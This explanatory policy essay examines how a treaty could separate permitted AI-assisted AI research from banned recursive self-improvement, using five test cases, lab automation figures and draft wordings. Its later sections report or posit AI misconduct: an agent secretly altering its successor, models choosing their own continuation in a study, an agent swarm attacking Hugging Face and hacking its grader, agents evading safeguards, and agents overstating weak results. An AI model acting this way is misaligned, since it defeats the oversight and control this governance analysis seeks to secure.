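# How a treaty could separate permitted AI-driven AI research from banned AI self-improvement

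## What is AI self-improvement, and why would a ban need a dividing line?

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make AI systems better. The term covers everything from a chatbot that rereads its own draft to a hypothetical system that designs its replacement without help. Governments worry mostly about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Laboratories already use AI for much of the work of developing AI, and a US congressman and the head of one leading laboratory have both proposed limits on how far this may go. A treaty that set such a limit would have to permit some of the work and forbid the rest. Where the line could fall depends on what people do when they build a model and which parts of that work they have handed over to AI.

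### How laboratories make a model

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, and a computation called a training run gradually adjusts them until the model does well at some task. For a language model, that task is mostly predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI and wants a ban on superintelligent AI, described this in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 as growing a system out of data instead of coding it line by line. He added that developers can test what a model does, but its inner workings stay largely opaque to them. Miotti is an advocate, but both points are standard.

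Shorter training runs follow the first big one. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains the method behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and further training on its successful attempts makes similar text more likely. During training, engineers save checkpoints (copies of the weights at a given moment), test them for skill and dangerous behaviour, and choose which to develop, release or discard. Inference comes after training and means running the finished model to do work. The model may answer single questions or serve as an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person guiding each one.

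AI systems now take part in nearly every stage of AI development. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, picking the next idea). In engineering, people at Anthropic supply a goal and Claude finds the method. By the company's count, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at running experiments that someone else has specified. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) adds that models generate training data for their successors, evaluate checkpoints and help steer training runs. A successor here means any new or altered model that an existing AI system helped to produce. For now,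 people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

### The loop, and why people fear it

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would follow. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving machines from Good to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey. The machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would raise its expected success.

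People worry about the speed of the self-improvement loop and about models passing faults on to their successors. Anthropic sketches a future in which the pace of AI development depends only on the supply of computing power and the discovery of better ways to use it, while people are left to check what the machines have made. This is already happening on a small scale at the company, where staff produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck. Today's models also occasionally act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic warns that such faults could compound as models build successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. The problem is worse because nobody can read through a successor's weights and remove the flaw. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the loop,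 if unchecked, could outrun "our ability to understand and control these systems".

Salvaggio doubts that the loop would produce runaway improvement. He compares a closed system feeding on its own output to a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. Agents that share the same training lack variety, and skill at problems a program can grade need not carry over to choosing good problems. He may well be right about present systems. Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though he thinks they could soon, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But Salvaggio's doubt affects when a ban would start to matter much more than where its line should run, and governments would want to draft the line before models can build their successors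 on their own.

### Why a flat ban fails

Suppose a treaty's only clause prohibited parties from allowing AI systems to improve AI systems. If an engineer asked a coding assistant to fix a bug in the program that trains next year's model, and the fix made training faster, the engineer's country would be in breach.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that researchers use "self-improvement" for models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct AI research. A literal ban on self-improvement would forbid all of these, including a chatbot correcting its own draft. No state with an AI industry would sign that. If one did, it and every other signatory would immediately be in breach, so breaches would not help anyone identify the programmes that are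 cause for alarm.

Adding the word "recursive" does little to clarify the term, because even a single company uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in two senses. In June 2026 Anthropic defined RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and added that nobody was there yet. Three months later Amodei used the same term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. A ban based on the June definition would forbid nothing that anyone does today, while one based on the September definition would forbid the current practice of every leading laboratory. By the end of November Amodei was referring to "full" recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent it, and calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible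 and undesirable.

Supporters of a ban also limit what it would cover. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and change its objectives "without human input", the news site Common Dreams reported in September 2026. Whether that wording could work in a treaty depends on what counts as human input.

### Permission and direction

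Two separate questions hide inside that phrase. Did someone responsible permit the work? And do people steer it?

Work is authorised, or sanctioned, when the person, company or state responsible for the system has permitted it. Work is human-directed when people make the important decisions, such as what to try, what to train and what to keep. The two often go together, which is probably why public debate conflates them. Talk of AI "escaping human control" can mean that the work is unauthorised or that people aren't directing it. But a person can permit work without directing it, for example by approving a budget and never checking how it is spent.

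Human direction also comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues sort the field by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the published work they surveyed has a human on the loop. Even a program that rewrites itself, which a ban would seem to target, can do so under human direction. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules.

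### Five test cases

Five situations are enough to show how far any proposed wording reaches.

1. An engineer asks an agent to speed up the code that trains a model, and reviews the result.
2. Agents choose and run experiments within a budget, and people decide what enters the next model.
3. A government orders that AI systems design, train and select each successor, with no human decision in between.
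4. Inside the programme of case 2, an agent alters its successor in a way nobody asked for.
5. An agent outside any programme obtains computing power and trains a successor.

The first two already have close relatives. Anthropic hands each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still gets through a fixed set of tests for correctness. That is case 1 in miniature, with the goal and the measure of success fixed beforehand. For something near case 2, in April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-based agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. (The result did not carry over cleanly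 to full-scale models.)

| Case | Authorised? | Human-directed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent speeds up training code | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Agents run experiments, people choose what goes in | Yes | In part: agents decide what to try, people decide what to keep |
| 3. State-ordered loop with no human decisions | Yes | No |
| 4. Agent secretly alters its successor | The programme yes, the alteration no | On paper only, since nobody knew of the alteration |
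| 5. Agent trains a successor on its own | No | No |

The two questions have different answers in Case 3. A government has ordered the work, so a ban on "unsanctioned" self-improvement permits it. But no person makes any of the decisions along the way, so a ban on self-improvement that is "not human-directed" forbids it. Both bans permit the engineer with the coding agent and forbid the rogue agent with its own computers. A negotiator who treats the two phrases as synonyms could therefore sign a treaty that permits the loop Good described, as long as a minister has approved it. A ban on unsanctioned work is also a weak promise between states, because each state can approve its own projects.

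A government running such a programme could reply that people do direct the work, because it gave the order, set the goal and can shut the programme down. If direction meant only setting a goal at the start, that reply would be correct, and a ban based on direction would forbid almost nothing. So the treaty would have to name the decisions that people must keep making. That list could be awkward to write, because in Case 2 people have already given up one of the three decisions in the definition, the choice of what to try, and many laboratories would want to keep it that way.

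Case 4 raises a different problem. The programme has a permit and people decide what enters the next model, but they don't know what they are approving. This need not involve anything like malice. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, researchers let models configure their own successors and checked whether each model trained the successor as its own continuation, subordinated it to itself, or handed it to the operator. Models that conceived of themselves as their weights chose continuation 11 percent of the time, averaged over five models. The choice was artificial, so the result gives no rate for real laboratories, but it does show that a model with control over its successor may sometimes use that control for something other than its assigned task.

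The nearest precedent for case 5 falls well short of it. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He does not describe any agent training a successor. He does worry that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet through a lasting network of hijacked machines, which would supply the computing power that case 5 requires. Treaties bind states, and the agent in case 5 is not under any state's control, so a state could promise at most to prevent such an escape and to respond if one happens.

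People can also direct work without authorisation, for example by secretly using their employer's agents and computers to train a private model. Company rules and criminal law already cover this, so it does not need a separate case here.

### Which "self"?

The word "self" is the least clear part of the term, because an AI system that improves "itself" might change any of three things.

An AI system might change its own weights, which requires training. It might instead change its instructions, memory, tools, or the control code that links its steps. Ren and colleagues call this layer around the weights the scaffold, and they write an agent as a pair, the model's parameters θ and the scaffold Σ, either of which can be improved. Scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo, and they need no training run. Or the system might leave itself unchanged and help build a successor,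 a separate model with its own weights.

A ban on systems that alter their own weights would miss the other two. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) considers how far a system could improve through its scaffold alone. It describes a system as S = (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the code and tools the system can change. The paper assumes that any given weights have a best quality, V\*(W), which no scaffold the model could build will exceed. Improvement through C alone must then level off at or below V\*(W), and unbounded self-improvement requires changes to the weights or the architecture, along with changes to the tests that define "better". This is somewhat reassuring for a treaty drafter, but it depends on the assumed ceiling. The ceiling could also be far above where the system began, and until the system nears it, each new scaffold may make further ones possible.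 The paper therefore warns against treating frozen weights as proof that the possibilities have stopped expanding.

Successors raise the opposite difficulty, since no model has improved itself in the plain sense of the word. An older model wrote code, made data and graded checkpoints, and the result was a different model. A definition could stretch "self" to cover a family line, since a successor may inherit its predecessor's objectives. But it would then exclude an engineer at one company who uses another company's model to write training code, even though an AI system has still helped to build a better one. The agent in case 1 is in a similar position, because it changes only the code that will train some other model, not its own weights or scaffold.

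The loop of AI improving AI can run through systems and models from any developer, so the drafters would probably do best to leave "self" out of the operative text. The text would refer instead to AI systems that take part in developing AI models, regardless of who made the systems or the models.

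## How much AI research do AI systems already do, and who directs them?

A treaty clause on AI systems that take part in developing AI models would cover more than 90 percent of the research and development at Anthropic, by the company's own count. OpenAI also reports heavy use of agents. Both companies published their measurements in September 2026, and each chose what to measure and how. The public has little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies also measure who does the work much better than they measure who directs it, and a treaty would need measurements of who directs it.

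### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company describes as a prototype, uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where the work is fully automated. At AL3, the AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", a person writes a high-level prompt, the AI completes most of the task, and the person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

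In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly 65 percent was at AL3. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic based these numbers on internal records, including Slack messages, which its own models rated. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Written records also capture some kinds of direction better than others. If two researchers settle an experiment over lunch and one of them then types a short prompt, the records may suggest that Claude did nearly everything. They could also understate Claude's share if staff write long instructions that Claude didn't need.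 Without an outside rating of the same records, nobody can tell how large either error is.

"Leads" is also weaker than it sounds. The definition of AL4 doesn't require Claude to choose the direction of the work, although "drives" in the title of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the finding, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, suggests that Claude does. A person who asks for a faster data loader and checks it afterwards has supervised an AL4 task, but has also decided what to try and whether to keep it.

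Choosing the direction of research is a separate skill, which Anthropic has tested on a small scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company compared Claude's choice of the next research step with the human researcher's, and Claude's score rose from 51 to 64 percent between tests. That is evidence of improving judgment, but picking a good next step in a project somebody else designed is much easier than deciding which project to spend the next three months on.

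In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked a little over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

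People at Anthropic see far more than those 50, because whoever launches an agent gets its result. But they may see only the result, while software checks the steps that led to it. An unrequested change to a successor, as in case 4, would be hidden in those steps.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because OpenAI measured different things. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

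Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent that makes no progress for eight hours still counts as a full workday. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the new bottleneck, and it names computing power as another limit on progress.

The post's main claim is that OpenAI has met its goal, announced in autumn 2025, of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

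In OpenAI's two goals, the intern works under human "direction", while the researcher would work under human "supervision". The difference may just be imprecise wording, but Fortune (2026) described the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. If that is right, OpenAI intends to let the system choose what to try. People would still decide what to train and what to keep, or at least be able to overrule the system on those decisions.

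For now the agents often need help. OpenAI found that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. An intern that can handle several days' work should easily manage tasks of that length, so the two claims are compatible only because the definition of the intern includes human direction. The intervention figure is also rough. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear, and a task that needed one small correction counts the same as one that needed five major corrections.

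OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using another Epoch AI scheme that divides AI development into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of every type of work, and their technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown markedly. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

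That last finding is weak evidence that people are in charge, because OpenAI counted tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. Choosing between two model designs might take one sentence, while the code to train the chosen design might run to thousands of lines. The planning share would therefore stay tiny even if agents made every choice.

According to the post, people at OpenAI still choose the research goals, pick the ideas and results worth following up, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. This covers all three decisions in the definition of human direction, but it is the company's description of itself, and OpenAI gives no measurement to support it.

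OpenAI's other disclosures have been uneven. In July it advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training stages of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. That makes Luna a successor in the sense used here. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, a safety document, never mentions Sol's contribution.

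### An outside check

Kirgis and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, wanted evidence about AI laboratories that the laboratories had not produced themselves. Most existing tests give an agent a task with a fixed score, such as making a training program faster, which leaves out the open-ended part of research. Other groups have had AI systems write whole papers and submitted them to conferences, but conference review is noisy. When NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many generated papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

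So the group ran what it calls a shadow evaluation. It took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for experiments, and full web access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the originals, and had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as reviewers.

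One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The agents completed all the engineering for both without human help, and the authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
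| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents failed despite proposing directions close to those the human authors had taken. They tested their ideas on small datasets, some hand-picked or synthetic, and wrote up negative results as substantive findings when the data were too thin to support them. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

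The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. To check whether their agent software had held the model back, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures recurred. The study's age is a harder problem, because both companies have since released stronger models.

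There is a more recent assessment, though outsiders can check less of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator reported on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised one conclusion in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. (Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, on the strength of what it expects from future models, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports.)

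Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at optimising models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. So for now, the work that agents do badly is close to the work that a treaty based on human direction would reserve for people, namely choosing the questions and judging the answers. A laboratory that obeyed such a rule today would give up very little. As agents got better at choosing and judging, it would give up more and be more tempted to cheat.

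### Chinese laboratories and government plans

Chinese developers have talked about the same goal in looser terms. Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, has said it aims to build a "fully self-training" model. Taken literally, this means a model that produces its own training data or runs its own training. People could still choose the goal, set the budget and decide whether to release the result, but Zhipu's phrase doesn't specify whether they would. Yao Shunyu, who became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025 after working at OpenAI, told a Beijing conference the following month that models were already learning and improving by themselves, though gradually. His examples included an American one, Claude writing most of the code for Anthropic's own coding tool. Remarks like these show what Chinese researchers expect, but not how much of the work at Zhipu or Tencent agents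 already do.

Governments mostly plan to use AI for science in general rather than for AI research. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 on the Genesis Mission told the US Department of Energy to build a platform where AI agents test hypotheses and automate research workflows. The order lists biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors as its first fields. AI development is not on the list, although better chips would speed it up. In August 2025, China's State Council put science first among the six areas of its AI Plus initiative and called for large scientific models, but most of the initiative is about spreading AI through the economy and public services. Britain's AI for Science Strategy and the European Commission's strategy for AI in science, both from late 2025, also aim at discoveries in fields other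 than AI.

None of these four plans sets a date comparable to OpenAI's March 2028. That helps negotiators, because no government would have to give up a flagship programme to sign. In practice, however, there is little difference between AI for science and AI for AI research. An agent that can design and run experiments on battery materials needs much the same abilities as one that runs experiments on training methods, so a national platform built for one purpose could serve the other.

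### Where present practice falls among the test cases

Most AI-driven AI research today falls between case 1, the engineer with a coding agent, and case 2, the agents that run their own experiments within a budget. Anthropic's AL3 work, which humans directed closely, is at or near case 1, as are most of the OpenAI tasks in which a person had to step in.

AL4 work is harder to place because the level measures how much of a task the AI completed, not who chose the task. A long coding job with a fixed goal is case 1, even if the engineer did little along the way. If an agent is asked to find out why a model forgets earlier instructions and picks the experiments itself, that is case 2. Anthropic's 26 percent is an unknown mixture of the two, so it doesn't show that a quarter of the company's research is already case 2. But the share of work that could be case 2 rose from under 1 percent to 26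 percent in six months.

Cases 4 and 5 involve agents acting without permission. Agents have done that, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but the companies count only work that somebody requested. Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's running totals could be used to identify an unrequested change to a successor, and an agent outside any programme would not appear in a company's records.

Neither company claims to be doing anything like case 3, the state-ordered loop with no human decision in it. Case 3 would require AL5 work throughout the process, and Anthropic reports none. The closest declared plan is OpenAI's automated researcher, which would keep a human supervisor. If Fortune's description is correct, that supervisor may be the only difference between OpenAI's system and case 3. A government that controlled such a system could order the supervisor removed, without further research.

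## What would a ban on self-improvement without human approval forbid?

Whether a government would breach a treaty by removing the human supervisor from an automated research programme depends on what the treaty requires of people. Several proposals since 2024 make human involvement the only test. They would let AI systems improve AI systems as long as a human approves, assists, directs or stays in control, depending on the proposal. These four requirements lead to different answers on case 3, the loop that a state orders and no person steers.

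### The Beijing red line

The oldest of these wordings comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first is that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This covers exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

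The signatories listed by IDAIS include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying also signed, as did people from Chinese industry, including Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu. Zhipu aims to build a "fully self-training" model. That aim can be consistent with the red line, which allows a model to train itself if people approve and assist.

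The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account.

Later meetings dealt more with enforcement than with wording. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the Venice statement of September 2024, would require frontier developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross lines such as the Beijing ones. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and checks. The London meeting of 2026 focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control only as one of the broader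 challenges ahead. Outside the Dialogues, more than 300 prominent figures have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 campaign that calls on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but endorses no particular list.

The Beijing scientists avoided most of the trouble with the word "self" by including new systems in the rule, so a successor is covered even though it is a separate model. The rule covers only new systems of "similar or greater abilities", which rightly excludes experiments that train tiny models. But an agent could also build a model that is weaker than itself at most things and better at AI research, and it is unclear from the text whether such a model would be covered.

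"Should be able to" is harder to interpret, because read literally it bans a capability even if no system uses it. The coding agent in case 1 does only what the engineer asks, but if it holds the credentials to start a training run without asking, its laboratory would already be in breach. The scientists probably meant that developers must build in controls that prevent self-improvement without a person's consent. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who should show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines.

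Developers probably can't show that today. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, strongly supports red lines but concedes this for systems based on large language models. If regulators insisted on proof, the approval clause would stop frontier development even if people had approved it. If they accepted ordinary testing, it would stop much less. The red line doesn't set a standard of proof, so two governments could sign it while expecting it to forbid very different things.

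### How much can one approval cover?

A requirement for "explicit" approval means that silence doesn't count as approval, but it still allows approval in bulk. An official could meet it by signing a single page that permits all model development in 2027.

So the drafters would have to decide what each approval covers. They could not require approval for every action, because there are too many. Anthropic's automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Checking them by hand, at one second each, would have taken about 1,700 full-time staff.

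Yearly approval has the opposite problem. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce a successor every three months, and each successor takes over the work of making the next. A permit signed in January covers four successors, three of them made by models that did not exist when the official signed, so nobody could have judged how those models would behave. The risk in a self-improvement loop grows with the number of generations, which a yearly permit does not limit.

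An approval could therefore expire whenever a new model takes over the work. Case 2 would be allowed, because people there already decide what enters each model. A state running case 3 would only have to add one signature per generation, but a minister could sign four times a year without reading anything. The drafters could make careless approval harder by specifying what the approver must receive beforehand, such as test results and a list of what the agents changed. Inspectors would have to check whether the approver used this material.

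The Beijing text requires a human's approval, so no AI system can approve a change in its own name. It is less clear whether a human can delegate approval to software. A research director might announce that she approves every change that passes an automated review. She has then explicitly approved a policy, and software decides each case under it. Laboratories already handle small decisions this way, and a treaty that forbade the practice outright would also forbid the work of the engineer in case 1, whose agent may run hundreds of automatically checked steps before he looks at the result.

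A rule against delegation would work better if it applied to a few named decisions, such as starting a large training run or deploying a new model. There is a precedent in nuclear weapons, where the decision that has to stay with a person is clear. The organisers of the *Global Call* list a ban on delegating "nuclear launch authority" to AI systems as an example, and say the United States and China have already agreed on the principle.

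Even an approver who makes the decision personally may depend on AI for the facts. If agents wrote the summary of what changed in the new model, the approver knows only what the agents reported. Another of the Beijing red lines partly covers this, under which no system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about crossing the other lines. But in case 4, where an agent secretly alters its successor, a single successful deception might be enough.

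### Does a state's order count?

In case 3 the person who gives the order is human, and the order is explicit. On any ordinary reading that is approval.

A human approval requirement arguably works only if one party asks and another is free to refuse. A domestic regulator can turn down a company, but a government that wants its own programme would be asking itself for permission. The treaty could give the decision to an outside body, though few governments with leading laboratories would accept that.

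The Beijing text requires human assistance as well as approval, so it might forbid some cases that an approval requirement alone would allow. That depends on what counts as assistance. If supplying chips, electricity and technicians is enough, every state programme meets the requirement. If people must take part in the intellectual work, case 3 does not meet it, because people contribute nothing after the order is given. The second reading seems closer to what the scientists wanted, as they titled this red line "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". But the text sets no minimum, so a single employee who adjusted one setting could claim to have assisted.

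The word also implies that the AI does the work and people help, while in case 1 the engineer does the work and the AI helps. That may be why people tend to leave it out. In the essay on the OECD's site, the same red line is a rule against a system copying or improving itself "without human approval". A negotiator who used that wording would omit the only word that could forbid case 3.

### Direction, oversight and control

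Heads of state and government used stronger terms in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published on 21 September 2026. They wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," but did not mention self-improvement. Twenty-two leaders and ministers had signed the call, none of them American or Chinese. They asked companies for safety testing and independent evaluation, governments for common standards and shared incident reports, and UN members to explore a new international institution.

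Oversight means that someone is watching, and control means that someone can step in. A government running case 3 could have both if its staff monitored the programme and could shut it down. The leaders defined none of their terms, so it is unclear whether one order at the start would count as human "direction". If direction covers what to try, what to train and what to keep, their sentence forbids case 3 more clearly than the Beijing red line does. It might also forbid parts of case 2, where agents choose the experiments.

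"Remain" is awkward too, because it implies that AI is under control now. A few lines earlier, the leaders describe AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. As a treaty clause, the sentence could put some of their own countries' companies in breach at the first such incident, though a political declaration doesn't need to be that exact. The proposed institution is more useful for a treaty. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. It could also define "direction" and revise the definition as the technology changes.

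### Khanna's treaty and his bill

Ro Khanna has made two proposals that differ more than the coverage suggests. On NBC's "Meet the Press" on 27 September 2026, he called for an "enforceable and verifiable" treaty in which the United States and China would ban recursive self-improving AI and accept some monitoring of frontier laboratories. According to the Indian news agency IANS, he defined such AI as AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and instead trains itself. He added that nobody can build this yet.

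This definition depends only on who does the training, not on permission or assistance, so it forbids case 3 no matter who ordered it. But training has many parts, and "by human beings" doesn't specify how many of them people must do. GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training stages of OpenAI's Luna. Khanna presumably doesn't think that Luna trained itself, since he believes the technology he wants to ban doesn't exist. A laboratory could hand one stage after another to AI in the same way and argue each time that people were still doing the rest.

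Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is a domestic bill. He gave a summary to CNBC, and The Next Web had not seen the bill when it covered the plan the next day, so the publicly available description is in a journalist's words. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that alter their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". The ban would end once federal safeguards were in place and an agency had approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and every frontier laboratory would have independent auditors inside it.

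Common Dreams described the ban as covering AI capable of improving itself and modifying its objectives without human input. In Stan's version, either kind of behaviour triggers the ban, and "on their own" seems to limit only the part about objectives and controls. In Common Dreams' version, the system must be capable of both, and the lack of human input appears to be a condition for both. A laboratory where people supervise a fast self-improvement loop could therefore break the law under Stan's version but comply with it under Common Dreams'.

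Despite its title, the bill would mainly require an agency's approval. Once safeguards exist, the agency could license a programme that involves very few human decisions. That may be reasonable in a domestic law, since the agency is separate from the companies it licenses and its auditors could see what they do. In a treaty, the same clause would let each government license its own self-improvement loop.

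The table applies all four wordings to the five cases, with the bill as Stan reported it.

| Case | Beijing red line | Call for Control | Khanna's treaty | Khanna's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent speeds up training code | Permitted, if the agent cannot act without consent | Permitted | Permitted | Depends on how the bill defines recursive self-improvement |
| 2. Agents run experiments, people choose what goes in | Permitted, if one approval can cover many experiments | Probably permitted | Unclear, since agents start some of the training | Depends on the same definition |
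| 3. State-ordered loop with no human decisions | Permitted, unless "assistance" means taking part in the work | Forbidden, unless one order counts as direction | Forbidden | Forbidden until an agency approves |
| 4. Agent secretly alters its successor | Forbidden, if the alteration counts as an improvement | Forbidden | Probably missed, since people still run the training | Unclear, since the agent changes another model and not itself |
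| 5. Agent trains a successor on its own | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The texts cover case 4 less well than one would expect. Khanna's bill lists objectives, containment and shutdown controls, so it seems aimed at this kind of tampering. But it bans a model only from changing its own, and the agent in case 4 changes those of the next model. The Beijing text covers new systems, but an agent that made its successor more loyal to itself without making it more capable would not obviously have improved anything. Replacing "improve" with "alter" would close that gap, but it would also cover a great many harmless changes.

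### Human control in the weapons talks

Diplomats have argued about similar words for more than a decade in talks on weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Campaigners want a ban on using such weapons to kill people without "meaningful human control". The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

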